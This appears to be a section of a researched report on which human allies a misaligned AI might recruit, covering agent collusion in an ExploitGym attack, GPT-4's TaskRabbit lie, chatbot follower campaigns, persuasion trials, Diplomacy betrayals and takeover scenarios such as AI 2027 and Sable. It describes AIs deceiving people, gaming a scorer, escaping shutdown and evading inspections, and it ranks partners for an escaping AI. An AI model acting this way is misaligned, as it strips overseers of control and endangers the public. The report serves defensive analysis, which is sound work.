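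Wijk and colleagues found that none of 1,200 agents tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it, which counts against relying on agents to act as informers. Even a small independent chance of reporting should have produced at least one informer among that many agents, so the copies evidently didn't decide independently. Some also wrote that they saw no way to report what they had found. Developers could easily fix this by giving agents a channel for reports and telling them to use it.

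The investigators describe no case in which the agents recruited an outsider. Some agents requested access to private datasets and got it, so a few dataset owners may have helped them without knowing who was asking. One agent made its request from a stolen account that looked well established, because it thought this would make approval more likely. Another asked the group for consent to email a dataset owner, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). These agents were willing to break into a company, but at least once they decided against writing to a stranger, a restraint Mythos 5 did not show.

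The investigation is limited because the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" by the collusion, because companies increasingly build agents to work together.

### Whether these agents went "rogue"

Sceptics think the word "rogue", which news coverage often uses for such agents, wrongly suggests that they turned against the people running them, when the software was pursuing an assigned task. In *Incident Report*, a blog post about the British test, Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI that "accidentally attacked other companies". On this view, people gave a program a hard task, removed the filters and gave it internet access, and the program kept trying to complete the task. In some other incidents,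 according to Anthropic, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

The sceptics are probably right about the motive. AISI says that the agent acted to complete its task, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5 had any other goal. The sceptics' reading fits the Hugging Face attack less well. ExploitGym's instructions specified the method agents should use, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task before joining it. They were trying to get a passing score by fooling the scorer, a goal their developers would reject.

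The AI's motive matters a great deal for predicting which partners it would seek, even if it makes no difference to a maintainer facing invented colleagues. An AI with lasting aims would have to consider whether it will need allies later and whether the people it deceives will trust it again, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task has no reason to consider either.

### People who have worked for AI agents

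Agents can also get help by paying for it. The best-known early example comes from a safety test that the group that later became METR ran on GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had steered the model towards TaskRabbit and operated the site for it, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could invent a cover story than that it could find and hire someone alone.

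In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude set prices, ordered stock and could ask Andon's staff to do physical work such as restocking, for an hourly fee. Claude once described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to look for another restocking service. This is a very minor example of an AI reconsidering a human partner. It arose from a mistake, and the new service would have been for the shop Claude had been told to run.

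RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, was built for AI agents to hire people for errands in the physical world. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can book them. Many people signed up within days. But when Reece Rogers of Wired offered his services there, he found little work, and much of what he found was publicity for AI start-ups.

Sign-ups are evidence that many people would take a job from an AI, but not of how many jobs agents offer. The agents on such a site usually have human owners who chose the task and supplied the money, so even a busy market would not show that AIs were hiring people for their own purposes. A busy market would make such hiring harder to notice, because people would be used to odd requests from software. A marketplace could reduce this risk by recording who owns each agent and telling the workers.

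### Users who campaigned for a chatbot

Some people have taken a model's side without being asked or paid. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were distraught and campaigned under the slogan "Keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people.

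Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the 2025 campaign and found two main motives. Some users had built their work around the model, while others felt a bond with it as a companion. Lai also found that losing the choice of model turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. This suggests that a company that needs to withdraw a model for safety reasons may face less resistance if it gives notice, lets people keep their conversations and explains the decision.

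The campaign shows that attached users can change a company's decision about a model, at least when the company loses little by giving in. But these users were asking for a product they liked, and OpenAI had not said that GPT-4o was dangerous. It is unknown how many would have kept campaigning if it had.

For a September 2025 essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez collected online posts by people whose chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas that repeatedly used the image of a spiral. These people posted manifestos on the personas' behalf, and some argued for AI rights. Users also shared texts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots or to preserve it for future models.

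Of all the real cases, this one looks most like an AI gathering followers, but it doesn't require the AI to have a plan. If a thousand chatbots develop odd personas and ten happen to encourage their users to post about them, outsiders will mostly see those ten, and anyone who copies the posts will spread them further. Chatbots also tend to go along with what their users say, so a user drawn to mysticism may have supplied much of the persona. Lopez's collection can't show how common the pattern was, because it consists of public posts by people who wanted an audience.

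### What persuasion trials have measured

Controlled trials give a better idea of how much a conversation with an AI can change people's opinions. In one of the largest, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The trial covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

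Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. In a study that *Nature* published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had American voters talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

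These are large effects for a short conversation, but the trials measured stated opinions. None of the participants had to risk a job or break a law, and Kalyvas's distinction between attitudes and actions in civil wars applies here too. Officials considering a serious offer would also have colleagues, advisers and time to check what the AI told them. On this evidence, an AI might find it easier to make the public more relaxed about AI than to persuade a particular minister to shelter it. The finding about accuracy suggests that checking an AI's factual claims would be a good defence in both cases.

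### Choosing and betraying allies in games

The board game Diplomacy involves something closer to choosing partners. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves simultaneously, so nobody can enforce a promise. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system, played 40 online games against 82 people who did not know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

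Meta tried to make Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing AI, largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues found a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, promised England protection, and then told Germany that England had been fooled. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won mostly through better tactics, while people were still better at deception and persuasion.

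General-purpose models have since played without a special planning system. In games that the media company Every organised in 2025 with 18 models, OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by misleading its allies. In one game, o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon another ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and later eliminated Claude. The games were informal and all the players were AIs, but they suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they betray an ally, so an AI's behaviour may depend heavily on which model it is.

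Simpler games show how models respond to betrayal. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player cheated once. A partner of such an AI would have to be very careful to avoid misunderstandings. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and it became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

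All these games supply the goal and the list of possible allies, and the relationship ends when the game does. There is still no documented case of a model comparing human groups by their long-term usefulness to its own aims. Researchers could look for this in a simulation by giving an agent a project that lasts for years and a choice of invented organisations that differ in strength, desperation and oversight. They could then compare the partners it approaches for an assigned project with those it approaches when trying to avoid being replaced. However, newer models often recognise tests, and a model with something to hide could choose the most innocent-looking partner.

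## Comparing states, firms, factions and followers as partners

There is no real case to study, so any comparison of possible partners has to rest on reasoning, on how human sponsors have behaved and on scenarios that forecasters have written. Most of the possibilities fall into six types: the firm that hosts the AI or a faction inside that firm, the state that leads in AI, a lagging power, a small isolated state, a criminal or armed group, and a scattered following of people with no organisation in common.

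The table gives rough judgements of what each partner could supply, how likely it is to help, how likely outsiders are to find out, and how likely it is to keep helping.

| Partner | Capacity | Willingness | Exposure | Reliability | Strongest reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host firm or a faction in it | Many computers, little industry | Already helping, without knowing it | Low until somebody audits it | Good until it replaces the model | It can retrain or delete the AI |
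| Leading state | The greatest | High if it trusts the AI, very low if not | Low while it trusts the AI | Good until it grows suspicious | It has other AI systems and the best means of catching a bad one |
| Lagging power | Large industry, fewer chips | Low, but higher if it fears permanent inferiority | Moderate, since many people would have to know | Uncertain | It is strong enough to seize the AI |
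| Small isolated state | Small | Higher, since few people have to agree | Low at home, higher abroad | Uncertain | It could sell the AI to a stronger state |
| Criminal or armed group | Very small | High, for money | High, because of police and informers | Poor | It attracts investigators |
| Scattered following | Many hands, no factories | High among a few people | High, since followers post in public | Poor for anything difficult | It can't build or defend much |

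### The host firm and the leading state

The host is the only one of the six that an AI doesn't have to find or persuade. But the host can delete or retrain the AI at any time, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons and without suspecting anything.

A faction inside the firm could reduce that danger by switching off the controls. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* follows a chief executive who fears the government will push him aside. He has private use of an unlogged model that never refuses requests, and he asks it to make the company's later AIs secretly loyal to him. The model needs access he doesn't have, so he pretends to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to provide it.

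The scenario assumes that the AIs really become loyal to the chief executive. If they were only pretending, he would be the unwitting partner of a misaligned AI, and AI Futures Project points out that the two cases would look basically identical from outside. He couldn't inspect the AIs' goals either, and the group hopes the risk of being deceived will deter people like him. It may not deter someone who has spent months taking advice from a flattering model. The same safeguards work against both cases, so the company's board doesn't need to know which one it is facing. The company could limit the chief executive's own access, require several people to approve any change to the monitoring, and keep no unrestricted models.

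A misaligned AI can gain the leading state as a partner through its host, without ever leaving the host's servers. In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, officials plan for a rogue AI, and the intelligence agencies worry mainly that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. In the ending where the AI race continues, Agent-4, the leading company's best model, never tries to do this. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it because a rival is only two months behind.

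Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 wins over the government with good advice, traded favours and ordinary lobbying. AI 2027 argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already want to believe it is safe. Agent-5 then convinces the military that the rival state is building terrifying new weapons, while the rival's AI makes the same argument to its side. Both governments waive their rules in special economic zones, where the AIs direct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

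A leading state is therefore the most useful partner a misaligned AI could have, as long as the state trusts it. A state that knew the AI was misaligned would be one of the worst allies, because it could replace the AI with another system and would lose little by shutting it down. Officials who plan only for an AI escaping abroad would be preparing for a less likely danger than an AI abusing the state's trust at home.

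### Lagging powers and isolated states

In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the leading state makes the opposite decision and orders the company to shut Agent-4 down. The rival state freezes its stolen copy too, but by then Agent-4 has moved itself to some cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers. Agent-4 then publishes its weights for anyone to run and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries.

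The AI wants governments as partners because they have most of the computers and the power, and because each one would give it access to influential people it could manipulate. It expects more from countries without a good AI system of their own. It tells their leaders that the leading state shut it down for refusing to be a tool of domination. It concedes they have reason not to trust it completely but argues they should trust the leading state even less. It promises that they can watch everything it does and unplug it whenever they like. If a leader seems open to temptation, it also mentions what it could do for them personally.

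The leading state threatens any government that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power to governments that let inspectors into their large data centres, and opens its own data centres to inspection in return. Its closest allies, who also get a vote on some important decisions, accept quickly. More than a dozen governments refuse because they would still depend on the leading state, and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

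The offer doesn't guarantee access to later, more capable models, so a country that accepted could still fall behind for good, which is the fear that made Agent-4 attractive. Real governments could address this fear directly by guaranteeing access, though that would require a large concession from the leading state. The inspections also might not work, because they depend on recognising Agent-4 by a "fingerprint" that it can't disguise, and according to the scenario's notes, there may be no way to do this.

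The governments that host Agent-4 gain little in the end. It uses the weapons and influence it has acquired to bargain with the leading state's AI for a share of outer space, and doesn't tell its hosts about this part of the deal. Some of those governments later fall, having realised too late that the AIs had betrayed them.

The human partner could also betray the AI. An isolated ruler has few backers to satisfy and may already be under such heavy sanctions that outsiders have little left to threaten him with. But the country would have few chips and little industry, so the AI could not build much for it quickly. The ruler might gain more by trading the AI to a stronger state for an end to sanctions than by keeping it. A lagging power has less need of such a trade, but its engineers could seize the AI's servers, study them and try to build an obedient version.

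### Criminal groups and followers

An AI that needed little might do without governments altogether. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the book's story of an AI called Sable that never bargains with a state. Sable steals its own weights and runs on 2,000 chips, a fiftieth as many as at the 100,000-chip site considered earlier. It obtains them through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and borrowing other people's machines.

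Just before its developer releases a small model, Sable also replaces it with one of its own design, which lets it deal with enormous numbers of people. It befriends lonely individuals, pays others to front its social media accounts and earns wages as a remote freelancer. It gives criminal organisations better tools, influences lobbyists and bribes researchers. One intermediary keeps advanced robots for it in a remote barn. None of these people has to do much or know whom they are helping.

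Sable can manage without a government mainly because it can rely on the rest of the economy. Other people run the power stations and chip plants, and its developer's customers pay for many of the computers it uses. Its helpers could not replace any of that if governments discovered Sable and cut it off.

Criminals would be willing but dangerous partners, since the police already watch many of them and an arrest could lead investigators to the AI. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, criminals are more valuable to Agent-4 as a threat to others than as workers. It secretly strengthens hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates, then helps governments fight the resulting crime, and some of those governments come to rely on it. If anyone discovers its part in a crime, it claims that a user tricked it into helping.

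Followers could supply money as well as labour. *Book Review*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, cites Truth Terminal, a chatbot with 250,000 Twitter followers and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million, as proof that an AI can make money. A human developer ran the account, so the example is better evidence that people will enrich an AI persona than that an AI could use the money unaided.

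Some apparent followers could also be tests. In AI 2027, the developers tell a model that an AI-rights activist has got into the building and wants to free it.

### A worked example

Analysts may want to turn ratings like these into a ranking. One simple way is to multiply them:

worth = capacity × chance of accepting × chance of staying unexposed × chance of keeping the deal.

Suppose the leading state has a capacity of 100, and compare two of the other types using invented numbers.

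| | Capacity | Accepts | Stays unexposed | Keeps the deal | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging power | 80 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Isolated state | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The lagging power ranks higher because it has eight times the capacity. But if its chance of accepting is 5% instead of 10%, its worth falls to 1.0 and the order reverses. Nobody can estimate a government's chance of accepting an unprecedented offer precisely enough to tell 5% from 10%.

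The ranking of partners also depends on how much help the AI can use. An AI that only needs somewhere to run a few thousand chips gains nothing from a partner's steel mills. If it can use a capacity of at most 5, the isolated state is worth 0.7 and the lagging power 0.125.

The uncertainty is even larger if every input could be half or double the figure in the table, as long as no probability exceeds 1. The lagging power could then be worth anything from 0.125 to 32, and the isolated state anything from about 0.09 to 16. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the original ranking is very weak evidence of which partner an AI would choose.

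The formula also treats the chances as independent, although a ruler desperate enough to accept at once may be the first to betray the AI. It also leaves out the harm a refusal could do to the AI. The lagging power refuses 90% of the time and the isolated state 60%, and either could then warn everyone else. If the AI lost 1 unit with each refusal, the lagging power would be worth 1.1 and the isolated state 0.8. If it lost 2.5, they would be worth −0.25 and −0.1, and the AI would do better not to approach either. Rewarding governments for reporting offers would make both less attractive, whichever is the likelier target.

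### How the best partner changes with capability

The limit on useful capacity would rise as the AI became able to organise more work. The next table adds a hired crew with a capacity of 2, a 90% chance of accepting, an 80% chance of staying unexposed, and an 80% chance of keeping the deal. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Most capacity the AI can use | Hired crew | Isolated state | Lagging power |
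|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

With these figures, the crew is the best choice until the AI can use a capacity of about 8, and the lagging power is best only above 56. The exact thresholds are not meaningful, but the order is plausible. An AI that has just escaped needs hired hands or a few followers to do things like sign a lease or fetch a package. An AI that can design robots and run factories, but doesn't have any, needs an industrial partner. A self-sufficient AI has no need for a partner.

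The middle stage, when AI knows how to run an industrial economy but still depends on people to do most of the work, could be long. In the debate with Cotra, Lee said it wouldn't be surprising if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years but too few robot bodies to use them. That period of dependence would give governments with factories some time to prepare.

But people could lose control well before the AI stops needing them, as Cotra warns. In AI 2027, the last month in which people still have a plausible chance of controlling their future is probably December 2027. The robot factories reach a million robots a month only at the end of 2028, and a few human industries still trade with the robot economy in 2029. By mid-2030 one AI has replaced both countries' systems, and it kills nearly everyone once people are in the way of its expansion. The AI therefore still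 needs the labor of workers in the special economic zones for at least a year after people have lost their chance of control. The workers have no reason to withhold that labor, because wages are high and nothing seems wrong.

Sable manages the change more brutally. According to SuperSummary, it causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and only its models can design the cures. This lets it choose whom to save, and it keeps alive the workers it needs to maintain its data centres. Factories then make humanoid robots to replace people as they die.

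The host doesn't quite fit this order, because it could be the best partner at every stage until it decides to switch the AI off. It is the best partner in the first part of AI 2027.

### Where the scenarios disagree

Four published scenarios give different answers about whom the AI works with.

| Scenario | Main partners | Why these |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Its developer, then the leading state, and a rival AI | They trust it with more and more |
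| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | A rival AI, then over a dozen governments, with criminals on the side | It joins the rival AI because it expects a shutdown, and turns to governments after the shutdown comes |
| Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* | Recruited collaborators, late in the story | It is outgrowing what remains of human governments |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Individuals, criminals and bribed researchers | It needs little hardware and can hide among paying customers |

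The first two disagree less than they seem to. Both describe much the same AI and differ mainly in whether it can count on its developer to keep using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both, admits that AI 2027's other ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks a real AI would probably resist, perhaps by escaping. On this view, an AI turns to outside partners when its host rejects it or seems about to. Other governments would then need a warning no later than a shutdown order.

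Yudkowsky and Soares differ more fundamentally because their AI doesn't need any government's consent. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that their story assumes a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. This matters for the choice of partners because, if Sable improved slowly, it would spend years depending on casual helpers who might notice something or get caught, and it might need a state's protection. The other scenarios also assume rapid progress, although AI 2027 defends the assumption at length.

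The writers also disagree about whether discovery would help. *Book Review* lists three steps in the Sable story that readers could dispute: that Sable's many copies work together, that Sable gets well ahead of other AIs, and that nobody works out what is happening in time to organise a response. Yet it expects that plenty of people would suspect something and that this wouldn't change the outcome much, just as people went on using leaded petrol for decades despite clear warnings. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, however, the leading state's response makes a difference. Agent-4 and its ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they settle for a deal. A reader who commented on that scenario thought that most people wouldn't care.

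The leaded petrol comparison is weaker than it looks, because the harm from lead was slow and hard to trace to anyone, whereas a government that learned an AI was running a neighbour's air defences would have an obvious reason to act. But finding out would help much less if the AI had already taken over that government's own defences, and the reviewer may be right about an AI as capable as Sable.

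The AIs also differ in how they treat other AIs. Agent-4 merges its efforts with a rival's AI, while Sable sabotages competing projects before they can produce an AI that matches it. An AI that is only slightly ahead may have to share power, which an AI with a large lead has little reason to do.

Agreement among these stories is weak evidence, because they don't come from independent sources. The AI Futures Project wrote or helped with both scenarios about Agent-4, and the second borrowed its treaty-enforcing AI from the first. Kokotajlo finds the second a bit too fast and too optimistic but takes it seriously because similar events often happen in the group's war games. Those games, though, share many of the group's assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares present only their ending as a real prediction and call the details illustrations.

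### What should raise concern about each type

Every sign in this table could have an innocent explanation, so each is a reason to ask questions and not proof of anything.

| Partner | A change that should raise concern | The measure that would most reduce its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Host firm or a faction in it | Managers switch off monitoring or widen access for a secret reason | Several people must approve such changes, including the chief executive's |
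| Leading state | Officials drop human approval because of a threat that only AI systems have reported | People check claims about rivals without using the same AI |
| Lagging power | Its technology leaps ahead without a matching rise in chips or researchers, and it stops accepting inspections | A guaranteed share of the benefits of AI, including later models |
| Small isolated state | It builds data centres far beyond its own needs, for a customer nobody can name | Tracking the chips it would have to import |
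| Criminal or armed group | It suddenly shows technical skill that its members lack | Customer checks by laboratories and firms that rent out computers |
| Scattered following | Supporters move from campaigning for a model to trying to obtain its weights | Strict limits on who can copy the weights, and a lawful way to raise concerns |

The leading state may be the hardest case, because the warning sign would look like caution. In AI 2027, each side's AI tells its generals that the other side is about to gain a decisive weapon, and each side then builds weapons that seem to confirm the other's fears. Intelligence officers might break this cycle if they could check the claim with human sources and simpler software. Direct talks would also help if people on both sides could compare evidence without their AIs preparing every briefing.

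The most sweeping proposal affecting the smaller partners is Yudkowsky and Soares's call for an international ban. According to *Book Review*, it would require anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 to keep them where inspectors from several countries could watch them. Sable's 2,000 chips would be 250 times that limit. A criminal group or a small firm would then find it hard to host such an AI without breaking a law that many governments were trying to enforce. The reviewer finds the limit startlingly low and doesn't endorse a ban now, but wants governments to build the ability to agree on one and enforce it.

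Such a rule would do less about an AI already running inside a monitored data centre, unless the inspectors could tell what it was doing. Measures against outside partners, such as chip tracking and rewards for informers, could even make a host more attractive. An AI left with nowhere else to go would have more reason to stay hidden and wait for its developer and government to give it more power. Governments that adopt these measures therefore need to improve the checks inside AI companies at the same time.
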